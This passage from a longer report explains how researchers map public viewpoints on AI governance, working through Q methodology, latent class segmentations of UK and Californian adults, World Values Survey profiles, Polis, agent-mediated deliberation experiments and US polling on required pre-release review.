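Ben said yes to outside testing when a pollster asked him. In this ranking, he places it at −1 because he ranks six other statements higher, three in the middle column and three in higher columns.

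The squares of the nine grid scores add up to 12, so the formula becomes *r* = 1 − Σ*d*²/24. From the top of the table to the bottom, Ana's and Carla's scores differ by 1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −2, 1, 1 and −1. The squares of these differences add up to 10.

| Pair | Σ*d*² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Carla | 10 | 1 − 10/24 = 0.58 |
| Ana and Ben | 30 | 1 − 30/24 = −0.25 |
| Ben and Carla | 32 | 1 − 32/24 = −0.33 |

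Nine statements are too few to establish that Ana and Carla share a viewpoint that Ben opposes, though their sorts make it seem so. Two unrelated sorts will correlate somewhat by chance, with a standard error of about 1/√*n* for *n* statements. Researchers therefore usually count a loading as significant at the 1% level only if it is above 2.58/√*n*, which is 0.33 for 60 statements, 0.47 for 30 and 0.86 for nine. In this grid, two sorts can correlate that strongly only if they are identical or differ by one swap between neighbouring columns.

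The result is also sensitive to small changes in ranking. If Carla swapped her top statement with the one about outside experts, her correlation with Ana would rise from 0.58 to 0.75. With three statements on each topic, the set leaves out most of what people argue about, such as who counts as an outside expert and how long a test may take.

### What separates one viewpoint from another

After rotation, the researcher produces one ranking of the statements for each viewpoint by averaging the sorts of the people who define it. These are usually the people with a significant loading on that factor and no other. Sorts that resemble the factor more closely count for more, with a weight of *f*/(1 − *f*²), where *f* is the loading. A loading of 0.8 gives a weight of 2.22, and 0.5 gives 0.67.

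Suppose Ana and Carla did define a factor together, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. Their weights would be 2.22 and 0.94. Outside testing would get a weighted total of 2.22 × 2 + 0.94 × 1, or about 5.4. Making careful developers pay, Carla's first priority, would get 0.94 × 2, or about 1.9. It would come fourth in the shared viewpoint, behind even equal access and published tests, which she put in the middle. Because a viewpoint is an average, a legislator who satisfied it might still disappoint some of the people who define it.

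The researcher then rescales the totals so that their average is zero and their standard deviation is one. To compare two viewpoints, it is necessary to know how much of a difference could be noise, since people don't sort in exactly the same way twice. The usual assumption is that two sorts by the same person correlate at 0.80. For a factor that *p* people define, the formulas are:

- reliability = 0.80*p* / (1 + 0.80(*p* − 1))
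- standard error of a score = √(1 − reliability)
- standard error of a difference between two factors = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A statement distinguishes two viewpoints at the 1% level if its scores differ by more than 2.58 times the standard error of the difference. If six people share one viewpoint and three share the other, the standard errors of their scores are 0.20 and 0.28, so the scores must differ by more than 0.88. A statement is a consensus statement if no two viewpoints differ significantly on it.

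People can easily read too much into the label "consensus statement". It includes statements that every viewpoint puts in the middle column, which may be ones nobody cares about. Small factors have large standard errors, so a study with few people will find more "consensus" just because it can't detect the differences. Participants may also have read the same sentence in different ways, which can't be detected from the scores.

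### Q studies of AI

Nobody appears to have published a Q study on whether to release advanced AI models, who may block them or who pays for any harm they cause. Most existing Q studies of AI are about using it. *Exploring university physical education teachers' artificial intelligence use intention profiles*, for example, is about whether teachers in China intend to use AI in their work.

*Transparency of Artificial Intelligence* (Sarris, 2019), a master's thesis at Leiden University, came closest to addressing governance. Sarris collected 233 statements from Dutch written sources, cut them to 54, and had 31 people in the Netherlands sort them from −5 to +5. He found three viewpoints. People with the first demand transparency as a condition for trusting AI, and prefer to keep humans central even when the AI is transparent. Those with the second would decide case by case, according to what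 is best for society. Those with the third worry that transparency could make AI perform worse, but accept it where it doesn't.

All three viewpoints are relevant to rules on published safety tests. The third group would support a company that wants to keep its test results private only if the company showed that publication makes the model worse. However, participants sorted the statements in 2019, before ChatGPT, and transparency is only one part of oversight.

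In a Q study, *Typology of civil engineers’ mental model about artificial intelligence*, Feili, Rajabi Shabankareh and colleagues (2026) reduced 85 statements from the literature to 31 and asked 11 civil engineers with at least ten years' experience to rank them. Three factors accounted for 67% of the variation in the rankings.

| Viewpoint | Engineers | Among the highest statements | Among the lowest statements |
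|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned-hopeful | 6 | Simple interfaces help adoption (+1.51); AI should show how certain its results are (+1.34) | Engineers often view AI as unreliable (−2.45); some see it as a threat to their roles (−2.26) |
| Black-box | 3 | Complexity makes AI a "black box" (+2.62); experience makes engineers more positive (+1.14) | Cost and weak infrastructure are major barriers (−3.15); engineers often view AI as unreliable (−1.49) |
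| Result-oriented | 2 | AI can analyse massive datasets (+1.25); it reduces errors and saves time and cost (+0.77) | Attitudes depend on training and experience (−2.31); AI supports predictive maintenance (−2.04) |

The table leaves out the most useful result for a debate about liability. The statement that the main worries are data security and accountability for AI-driven decisions scored +1.26 in the concerned-hopeful viewpoint and −1.46 in the black-box one. The 2.72 difference is about three times the 0.88 needed for factors of six and three people. Both groups disagree that engineers consider AI unreliable, so a poll on reliability might have grouped them together. A rule on who is responsible for a faulty design would probably matter much more to the concerned-hopeful group.

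Even their shared rejection is not a clear consensus, because the scores of −2.45 and −1.49 differ by 0.96, just enough to count as significant under the usual formula. Feili and colleagues report no consensus statements, so the study doesn't establish what all three groups agree on.

The viewpoints are unevenly supported. One engineer has significant loadings on two factors (0.54 and 0.49), and another has loadings of 0.51, 0.45 and 0.42 on the three, yet both count towards the first viewpoint. Without them, it would have four people. The other two viewpoints have three people and two people, although the paper recommends four to six for each. The paper also calculates the significance threshold with 32 statements instead of 31, but this doesn't change the grouping. It lists a high-scoring statement about feedback from engineers that isn't in its published set.

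Many of the statements are about what engineers in general think or know. A participant who agrees that "many engineers do not know the differences between AI, machine learning, and deep learning" is describing colleagues, and may know the differences. A study of AI release would have the same problem with "many people fear advanced AI", because participants could agree with it whether or not they were afraid themselves.

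### Whether the factors are stable

Researchers can extract two factors or five from the same sorts. To choose how many to keep, they consider how much of the variation each solution explains, how many people load clearly on one factor, and whether the extra factor makes sense given the interviews. They can also use parallel analysis, in which a factor should explain more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. If two solutions remain plausible, researchers can correlate their factors to see which viewpoints appear in both.

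Leave-one-out tests check whether a viewpoint depends on a single participant. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used one in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, which compares the moral priorities of people and language models. Their 35 human participants sorted 140 statements into a fixed grid of nine columns, and the analysis gave three factors. The researchers then removed each participant in turn, repeated the analysis with the other 34, matched the new factors to the original ones, and correlated the matched factors' scores for the statements.

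| Factor | People who define it | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic Protection | 22 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Civic Decency | 8 | 0.981 | 0.910 |
| Liberty & Accountability | 5 | 0.950 | 0.751 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that no single person drives the result. The averages support this, but the third factor changed noticeably when one particular participant was missing. This is expected when only five people define a viewpoint. Two engineers define the civil engineers' result-oriented viewpoint, so removing either would leave one engineer's opinion.

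A leave-one-out test also provides little evidence about people who were never in the study. Zheng and colleagues recruited through personal networks, so the 34 people who remain after each removal come from the same circles. The participants lived in 22 countries, but 31 of the 35 were under 35. The researchers acknowledge that the results, though stable, still depend on the sample, the language and the statements. A harder test would be to give the same statements to a newly recruited group and see whether the same factors appear.

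Repeating the sort with the same people tests whether their opinions are stable over time. Feili and colleagues had two of their engineers sort again after one week and after two. The correlations with the first sort were between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the 0.80 that the standard formula assumes, though two people are a very small sample for checking that assumption.

### The dispute over the method

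Kampen and Tamás (2014) argued in *Overly ambitious* that Q methodology doesn't deliver the insight into human subjectivity that it promises, and called it "inappropriate for its declared purpose". Brown, Danielson and van Exel replied in *Overly ambitious critics and the Medici Effect* (2015) that such critics had never tried the method to see whether their abstract objections held up in practice. The title compares the critics to the members of the Medici family who, as the story goes, rejected Galileo's evidence but refused to look through his telescope.

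That complaint is partly fair, but someone can find a flaw in a method without having used it. The objections to small samples, forced grids and the researcher's influence each need an answer.

#### Small samples

Kampen and Tamás objected that a Q study can't find more factors than it has statements. Brown and colleagues replied that they had never seen this argument, and that the data are the relations between statements, not separate responses to each one. The mathematical limit is real but hardly matters in practice, because a study with 40 statements could in theory yield dozens of factors, and most studies report two to five.

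The number of participants is a more serious limit. A viewpoint can't show up as shared unless at least two participants hold it. If 5% of the public holds some viewpoint and a researcher recruits 30 people at random, the chance of getting two or more holders is only about 45%. With 60 people it rises to about 81%. Q researchers reply that they don't recruit at random, but look for people likely to hold unusual opinions. This helps more with viewpoints the researcher already suspects, such as support for open weights among programmers, than with those nobody has thought of. A Q study can therefore show that a viewpoint exists much more convincingly than it can show that there are no others.

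#### Forced grids

Critics object that a fixed grid may force people to make artificial choices. Someone who strongly supports ten statements and doesn't care about the other thirty has to invent an order for those thirty. Defenders answer that the order near the middle barely affects the correlations, because scores close to zero add little to them. They also say that agreement needn't end at the column marked zero.

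The study by Zheng and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. Their grid puts 56 of the 140 statements below zero, although most of the 140 are statements few decent people would reject. The instructions described the lowest column as "extremely unacceptable", yet in the Empathic Protection viewpoint, one of the eight statements in that column is that a society with high levels of homelessness and hunger is failing morally. People with an empathic viewpoint are unlikely to find concern about hunger unacceptable. More likely, they needed to put something in that column, or understood it to mean "least important".

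A study of AI release could have the same problem, since almost everyone agrees that models should be safe. The label "least important to me" would suit the bottom column better than "disagree", and the researcher could ask participants to mark where on the grid their agreement ends. Feili and colleagues avoided the problem by letting engineers put as many statements as they liked at each level. But an engineer could then rate every safeguard as equally important, as people can in ordinary surveys, and the fixed grid is meant to prevent this.

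#### The researcher's judgement

Researchers choose the statements, the number of factors and the factors' names. Defenders of the method point out that participants do the sorting, so a researcher can't decide in advance who will agree with whom. Sarris's thesis partly supports this argument. He expected to find supporters of transparency, opponents, and people who would judge by context. The group closest to the opponents was more open to transparency than he had predicted, so the results corrected his theory. But he had used the same theory to select the 54 statements, so participants with a viewpoint outside it would have had few statements to express it with.

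Researchers have more freedom when they name the viewpoints. Feili and colleagues interpret the black-box viewpoint as a need for transparency and explanations. Yet the statement that engineers prefer transparent, explainable and traceable systems ranks among the highest in the concerned-hopeful viewpoint and isn't one of the defining statements of the black-box viewpoint. A person may well think that AI is a black box and not mind. Likewise, the paper links the concerned-hopeful viewpoint to worries about losing professional identity, although the engineers who hold it ranked the statement about a threat to their roles second from the bottom.

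Readers can catch such problems only if the researcher publishes every statement and its score in every factor. It would also help if a second person named the factors without seeing the first person's names, or if participants could say whether the description of their viewpoint fits. These checks let others dispute the researcher's judgement, though they don't remove the need for it.

#### Existence and frequency

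Even a well-run Q study can't show how common a viewpoint is. Twenty-two of the 35 people in the study by Zheng and colleagues define Empathic Protection, but this doesn't mean that 63% of the public thinks that way, because the researchers didn't choose participants at random. For the same reason, a viewpoint with two participants could be rare or held by millions. To find out, a researcher could survey a large random sample, using either a short description of each viewpoint or the few statements that best distinguish the viewpoints.

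## Groups found by clustering survey answers and votes

A segmentation can estimate how common a set of opinions is, which a Q study cannot do. Researchers ask a large sample the same questions, sort the respondents into segments, and calculate each segment's share of the population. However, they usually don't get the ranking that participants in a Q study produce.

### How researchers make a segmentation

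The researcher first chooses which answers to compare, and this choice can determine the result. Suppose four respondents, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan, each answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Worried about AI | Wants early access to new models | Trusts the government to control AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Carla | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Dan | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A common measure of how far apart two people are is *d* = √Σ(*x* − *y*)², where *x* and *y* are their answers to the same question. On the first two questions alone, the distance between Ana and Carla is zero, as is the distance between Ben and Dan. Adding the question about trust puts Ana 4 points from Carla but only 3.6 from Dan. An algorithm that sorts people into two groups would now pair Ana with Dan and Ben with Carla, although nobody has changed an answer. A newspaper could report that the country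 is split over the dangers of AI based on the first grouping, or over trust in government based on the second.

The number of questions on each subject also affects the groups. If a survey has five questions about worry and one about trust, the answers about worry will mostly determine the distances between respondents unless the researcher corrects for the imbalance.

K-means, a clustering algorithm, starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each respondent to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its respondents, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. Ward's method starts with every respondent alone and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the spread of answers within groups.

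Latent class analysis uses probabilities instead of distances. It assumes that the population contains several hidden classes, and that once you know a person's class, one of their answers tells you nothing more about the next. The probability of a person's whole set of answers **y** is then

P(**y**) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ P(*y*ⱼ | *k*)

where πₖ is the share of people in class *k*, and P(*y*ⱼ | *k*) is the probability that a member of that class gives the answer *y*ⱼ to question *j*. Σ adds over the classes and Π multiplies over the questions. Software searches for the shares and probabilities that best fit everyone's answers.

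Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the public falls into two classes. Class A has 60% of the public; 90% of its members want strong AI laws and 20% trust the government. Class B has the other 40%; 80% of its members want strong laws and 70% trust the government. For someone who says yes to both, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.108 for class A and 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224 for class B. Dividing 0.224 by the total of 0.332 gives a 67% chance that this person belongs to class B. Researchers usually put each person in their most likely class, so about a third of the people with these answers would be put in the wrong one. The question about laws barely separates the classes, because most people in both say yes.

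A model with more classes never fits the data worse, so researchers need a reason to stop adding them. Many look for the lowest Bayesian information criterion, BIC = *p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*, where *p* is the number of values the software has to estimate, *n* is the number of respondents and *L* measures the fit. With 20 yes-or-no questions and 3,000 respondents, each extra class adds 21 values and raises the penalty by about 168 points, so −2 ln *L* must fall by more than that to lower the BIC. Researchers also judge whether they can make sense of the classes, and then name them.

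### Six groups in the UK

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) used latent class analysis to sort UK adults into six groups. Stone is the executive director of Diffusion, which published the report in June. Diffusion ran the survey with CPS Insights, and YouGov collected the answers from an online panel between 27 November and 19 December 2025. Philanthropic donors paid for the work, and Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* page names the Minderoo Foundation as a partner. Stone writes that no funder influenced the findings, but the report does take a side by advising politicians to back an independent AI regulator with legal powers.

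The report gives its sample as 2,911 adults in some places and 2,774 in others. YouGov surveyed 2,911 people, but according to the methodology in the web edition of Diffusion's *UK Compass*, those who preferred not to state their ethnicity or education received a weight of zero, so the percentages are based on 2,774 people.

The stated margin of error is ±2.7 percentage points, wider than the ±1.9 expected for a random sample of 2,774 people. This is probably partly because the survey included extra Black and Asian respondents and extra voters in closely fought constituencies, whose answers must then be given less weight. A margin of 2.7 points corresponds to a random sample of about 1,300. By the same calculation, a percentage for the smallest of the six groups could be off by about eight points.

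Stone grouped people by how concerned or excited they are about AI, whom they trust, whether they think it is moving too fast, and who they think will gain from it. The last column of the table combines survey answers with Diffusion's interpretation of them.

| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Have used AI | What its members want from regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 81% | Room for companies to innovate, though most also support stronger government powers |
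| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 83% | Strong rules that still let people enjoy AI's benefits |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 82% | Detailed, enforceable proposals that they can examine |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 44% | Stronger rules, without much enthusiasm for any particular proposal |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | 52% | Strong laws and enforcement they can see |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 31% | Someone competent who will make companies comply |

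The groups differ much less on regulation than on AI itself. Asked to choose, 85% of adults said the country needs strong laws to force companies to make AI safe, while 10% said it should trust companies to innovate responsibly and government shouldn't stand in the way with more rules. Support for strong laws was 94% among the Pragmatic Sceptics and 96% among the Alarmed Populists, the two groups whose votes Diffusion considers most volatile. The other four groups must average about 80% for the total to be 85%. Neither option suited people who distrust companies but also dislike regulation.

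Trust in the government separates the groups far better. 41% of Market Optimists and 38% of Hopeful Regulators trust it to control AI, compared with 10% of Pragmatic Sceptics and 3% of Alarmed Populists. The overall figure is 18%, which implies roughly 12% for the remaining two groups. Hopeful Regulators and Alarmed Populists may therefore both ask for a strong law, but Hopeful Regulators are much more likely to trust the government to make it work.

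Diffusion reports that the six groups predict policy views better than any single demographic trait does. This is partly true by construction, because the groups were based on people's feelings about AI, which gives them an advantage over traits such as age or sex. A fairer test is a question not listed among the inputs to the grouping, such as whether the National Health Service should share anonymised patient data with trusted researchers and companies. Market Optimists supported this by 71% to 24%, while Alarmed Populists opposed it by 69% to 23%. The groups therefore help predict views beyond the answers used to form them, although trust in companies probably affects both group membership and answers to this question.

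Party loyalty poorly predicts which group someone belongs to. Nearly all Alarmed Populists are worried about AI, but 25% support the right-wing Reform UK and 28% support the Greens. This fits NatCen's finding that support for AI regulation is equally high among people on the left and right.

#### How the groups reacted to a proposed regulator

Respondents also listened to five recorded messages about AI policy and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each one as it played. One message proposed giving the UK AI Security Institute independence and the power to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. During the twelve seconds that introduced these powers, every group's score rose by 11 to 18 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest group shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7. When respondents rated the message again afterwards, Alarmed Populists gave it 79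 and Pragmatic Sceptics 77. The Uncertain Middle gave no message more than 66.

This is good evidence that the idea appeals widely, but weaker evidence that people would still support it after hearing arguments against it. The message presented only one side and didn't mention cost or delay. "Switch off" also suggests a system that is already running, so a listener could approve without wanting the regulator to delay a release.

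A message about keeping AI under human control in the long term scored lowest while people listened, ending at 66. Alarmed Populists rated it higher afterwards, at 77. But in Diffusion's April 2026 focus groups, some participants dismissed the idea of losing control of AI, and one called it "scaremongering". The name "Alarmed Populists" could mislead, because many of them may be alarmed about jobs, prices and fake videos rather than human extinction. Those worries lead to different demands than a fear of uncontrollable machines does.

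### Five groups in California

Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, which predates the UK groups, used cluster analysis to find five groups among 1,400 Californian adults surveyed between 29 April and 8 May 2025. The survey oversampled Black, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and tech-savvy respondents. Statewide, 70% wanted strong laws and 18% would trust companies to innovate responsibly.

| Group | California | UK | Want strong laws (California) | Who belongs to it |
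|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 16.3% | 48% | Mostly men in both places |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 12.8% | 70% | Mostly men in California; women are over-represented in the UK |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 14% | 16.3% | 81% | Mostly people without a degree in California; the most educated group in the UK |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 19.5% | About 73%, averaged with the disengaged | Mostly women in both places |
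| Disengaged | 30% | 35.2%, in two groups | About 73%, averaged with the Alarmed Populists | The oldest UK group is here; in California, the Alarmed Populists are oldest |

Diffusion reports that the UK groups closely mirrored the Californian ones. However, its UK analysis kept the Californian structure, except that it split the disengaged into the Uncertain Middle and the Disengaged Traditionalists. The match was therefore not discovered independently, and a team that had never seen the Californian results might have grouped people differently.

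Shared names also make the groups look more alike than they are. In California, 58% of Pragmatic Sceptics had used a popular chatbot, and those with jobs often worked in construction or retail. In the UK, 82% had used AI, and 72% were in the higher social grades, which cover professional, managerial and administrative work. A campaign message written for well-read graduates in the UK group might not suit young builders in the California group. Among Hopeful Regulators, 68% were excited about AI in California, compared with 42% in the UK, where slightly more (46%) were concerned.

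Bryson Gillette's "bought in" and "not bought in" groups avoid some of these problems because the pollsters set the sorting rule themselves, and anyone can see who belongs in which group. That rule puts people who support a ban in the same group as people who want proof of safety. Clustering could separate them, but only if the survey includes a question the two answer differently.

### Profiles that leave AI out

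*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, tests whether opinions about AI belong to a wider outlook on life. Groups built from those opinions alone can't show this. Flanders and Nungsari used provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and social conditions. They grouped people by 243 survey items on matters such as religion, family, politics, trust and social position, leaving out the question about AI. They then compared what each group thought of AI.

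Their software first reduced the answers to ten dimensions while trying to keep similar people close together. Ward's method then merged neighbouring groups. Flanders and Nungsari compared solutions with 10 to 15 groups and chose 11. Their criteria included the silhouette score,

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is a person's average distance from others in their own group and *b* is the average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the person clearly belongs, and a score near 0 means that they are on the border. The median for the 11 groups was only 0.232, so the boundaries are blurred.

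#### Whether the same groups come back

Flanders and Nungsari then drew the 11 groups three more times with different technical settings. To compare two groupings, they used the adjusted Rand index, which looks at pairs of people. Let *A* be the number of pairs that the first grouping puts together, *B* the number that the second puts together, *S* the number that both put together, and *N* the number of all possible pairs. Chance alone would make *S* about *AB*/*N*, so the index is

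ARI = (*S* − *AB*/*N*) / ((*A* + *B*)/2 − *AB*/*N*)

It is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict.

For example, moving one person between two groups of three makes groups of two and four. The six people form 15 possible pairs, with *A* = 6, *B* = 7 and *S* = 4. Chance would give 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 shared pairs, so the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. The two groupings treat 10 of the 15 pairs alike, counting pairs that both keep apart. This 67% agreement is much higher than the index because much of it would occur by chance.

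The three alternative groupings had agreement scores between 0.430 and 0.678 with the main one. These scores are far above chance, but changing a setting would still put many people in a different group. When each country supplied the same number of people, the scores were 0.425 and 0.431. The 11 profiles are useful for describing a varied population, but they shouldn't be read as 11 naturally distinct types of people.

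#### What the profiles reveal about AI

Among survey respondents who said AI is either good or bad for humanity, the share who said "good" ranged across profiles from 49.1% of religious social traditionalists to 62.2% of secular private-choice individualists. Religion doesn't explain the order, because the share was also above 60% in three profiles with a religious or traditional outlook.

Despite the 13-point gap, the profiles account for only 0.70% of the variation in people's answers. In a typical profile, the share saying "good" is about four points from the overall 57%. Knowing a person's profile is therefore almost no help in predicting their opinion of AI. By the same calculation, the six UK groups account for about 27% of the variation in concern about AI, but concern was one of the answers used to define them.

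Optimism about science and technology in general was the best predictor of a good opinion of AI, though its strength varied by profile. One standard deviation more optimism went with a 16.6-point higher chance of saying "good" among secular cosmopolitan choice liberals, compared with 4.7 points among agentic associational traditionalists. Secular thinking went with a better opinion of AI among secular moderate pluralists and possibly a worse one among institution-trusting civic joiners, though that estimate was uncertain.

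These effects of context depend on how people are grouped. In the main grouping, eight of the eleven themes that Flanders and Nungsari studied were linked to opinions of AI more strongly in some profiles than in others. Only science optimism also showed such a difference in all three alternative groupings, which gives reason to doubt the other seven. The survey question about AI is also too broad to show what people want done about releases.

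### Polis and votes on other people's statements

Researchers wrote the questions in all these surveys, but on Polis, an open-source online tool, participants do much of the writing. They submit short statements, such as "outside experts should test a model before release", and vote agree, disagree or pass on statements by others, though they don't have to vote on every one.

The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, scoring agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It then finds the two directions in which participants' votes differ most and uses them as the axes of a map. Participants who vote alike appear close together, and k-means divides the participants into groups by their position on the map.

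Polis also looks for statements that win support in every group. For each statement, it multiplies together one number per group,

(*agreements* + 1) / (*votes* + 2)

which is close to the share of that group's voters who agree. The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with only a few votes from scoring near 0 or 1. Because the numbers are multiplied, one hostile group can pull the whole score down.

Here is an invented case with a group of 80 people and a group of 20, all of whom vote.

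| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone should get a new model on the same day | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 0.21 |
| Outside experts should test a model before release | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.47 |

An ordinary poll would rank same-day access first, but Polis ranks outside testing first because most people in both groups support it. This protects a minority from a large majority, but it also favours vague statements, since people can agree with "AI should be safe" for conflicting reasons. The organisers also influence the results by choosing the opening question, usually supplying the first statements, and deciding which submissions to reject as duplicates or off topic.

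The best-known use of Polis for AI is Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked a sample of Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants wrote statements and voted on them. They fell into two groups based on their votes, but the groups agreed on many of the statements. The organisers turned widely supported statements into a written "constitution" and trained a language model to follow it. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, cite this work as a way to train models on the values of a particular population. The results reveal little about views on release, though, because a rule that a chatbot should be honest doesn't settle who decides when it goes on sale.

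### AI agents that speak for people

Polis can handle many participants, but each still has to write or vote themselves. Anthis and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind tested whether AI agents could take over part of this work. An agent interviews a person about an AI safety topic, then argues for that person's opinions in a discussion with other agents. After each round, another AI system revises a draft policy.

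The researchers first tried this with simulated people, whose agents discussed how to govern large swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents had already agreed, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the resulting policy. This agreement may not reflect real consensus, because a freely worded policy can include a sentence each person likes without requiring anyone to give something up.

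Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to budgets. The agents had to divide 100% of a budget among four priorities, so more money for one meant less for the others. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. This revealed the disagreements that the written policies had obscured.

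#### What 746 people thought of their agents

In the main experiment, 746 US adults tried three ways of setting such a budget, in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for having an agent speak for them and 6.1 for the single system.

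Anthis and colleagues summarise this by saying that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire after each process, in which agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single system and taking part in person scored 0.38 above it (0.26 / 0.38 = 68%). For the experiment's two other measures of satisfaction, the same calculation gives 58% for the direct comparison at the end and 40% for ratings that people gave during the process. Agents did better than the single system on every measure, but the summary uses the highest of the three satisfaction figures.

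Participants generally agreed that their agent represented their opinions accurately and didn't say things they wouldn't have said. These are self-reports, and an agent could repeat a person's opinions faithfully but still give in on the one that mattered most. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and another reported having "no agency in the discussion". Ratings of accuracy explained almost none of the preference for taking part in person, so people seem to want to take part even when they think their agent has stated their case correctly.

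Taking part also gave people more chance to change their minds. Their preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and by 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. Nobody in the experiment discussed anything with other humans, which is an important gap in the comparison. When asked to imagine that option, participants split evenly between it and the agents.

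#### Unequal influence

In a separate experiment with simulated people, some got their way more often than others. The researchers varied the instructions across 5,947 discussions and compared each simulated person's preferred budget with the final one. Their measure was 100 − ½Σ|*p* − *g*|, where *p* is the percentage the person wanted for a priority and *g* is the percentage the group gave it. If someone wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settled on 25 for each, the score would be 80.

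Agents brought the result closer to their person's wishes if the person told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for exact percentages. Telling them to exaggerate those percentages also helped, but less than asking honestly. Agents that spoke later had more influence. Comparing underlying models, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

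These differences would be a serious problem in a real decision about AI. A company or campaign group that knew how to instruct its agent could gain influence without more supporters or better arguments, and whoever ran the system could favour someone by letting their agent speak last. In the main experiment, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation of this kind. Anthis and colleagues suggest limits on how often each agent may speak, but haven't tested whether these would make the process fair.

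### Which groups match the three answers on release

Both Diffusion surveys found enthusiasts, users who like AI but want rules, worried critics, and a large group with little interest in the subject. These groups recur partly because Diffusion reused its own categories. Flanders and Nungsari group people by their general values and do not find the same groups, so the groups describe attitudes to AI better than broader outlooks on life.

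Neither Diffusion survey asked when a company should release a frontier model, so any match between the groups and the three answers has to be inferred from related questions. Hopeful Regulators come closest to wanting release after independent checks, because they use AI heavily, many are excited about it, and they want strong rules. Alarmed Populists may support a pause, since 89% of them in the UK say AI is moving too fast, but the high score they gave the proposed regulator suggests that many would accept checks instead. Pragmatic Sceptics could go either way. The disengaged make up about a third of adults in both places and have no obvious answer, although they would probably choose one if a pollster offered them three options.

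In California, more Market Optimists wanted strong laws (48%) than would trust companies (37%), although the group's name suggests they would let developers decide. In the UK, 54% of Market Optimists think the pace of AI is about right. The group makes up 14% of California adults, so its members who would trust companies are about 5% of all adults in the state. Among Hopeful Regulators, a larger group, 24% would trust companies, which is another 5% to 6% of the state's adults. In total, 18% of California adults would trust companies, and more than two-thirds of them are not Market Optimists.

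## Who should approve a release and set the rules

The Californians who told Diffusion that they wanted strong AI laws may still disagree about who should be in charge. They have at least four things to settle:

- whether developers must submit a model for review or may choose to;
- whether the company, the government or an independent body reviews it;
- whether a state, a country or a group of countries sets the rules;
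- whether the reviewer can block a release or only give advice.

| Arrangement | Required? | Who reviews | Level | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Federal government | National | No |
| White House Accord | No | Company teams and outside auditors | National | No |
| Injunction that Florida wants against OpenAI | Yes | External verifier | State | Yes |
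| Approval of new medicines in the US | Yes | Federal government | National | Yes |

The possible answers combine in 36 ways (2 × 3 × 3 × 2), and someone who tells a pollster they support oversight may want only a few of them.

### Required review and government standards

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between required and voluntary review, and then between government-led and company-led standards. The figures for each party come from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

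| | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required review | 65% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| Voluntary review | 22% | 19% | 24% | 22% |
| Government-led standards | 62% | 67% | 61% | 57% |
| Company-led standards | 24% | 23% | 25% | 25% |

Both options in the question about required review had the federal government do the testing, so the answers show that most voters want companies to be required to take part. The other question covered both writing the standards and judging whether companies meet them. Neither question included an independent reviewer as an option or specified what would happen to a model that failed.

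The parties differ little, and the eight-point gap on required review could be due to chance. The margin of error is ±4.2 points for the whole sample, which implies about ±7 for one party and about ±10 for the gap between two. Age may matter more, since only 50% of voters under 35 chose required review.

The AI Policy Institute has a stake in these results. It describes its research as independent, but *New Polling* (2026) promotes the institute's polls as evidence that voters "want lawmakers to act", and *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) publicises support for particular bills.

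The institute recruited the voters through opt-in web panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Weighting can correct for having too few Republicans, but not for unmeasured differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't. The margin of error doesn't cover those differences either. In 2023 the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar results. This is reassuring about the institute's panel supplier, but less so about online panels in general, because YouGov also uses one.

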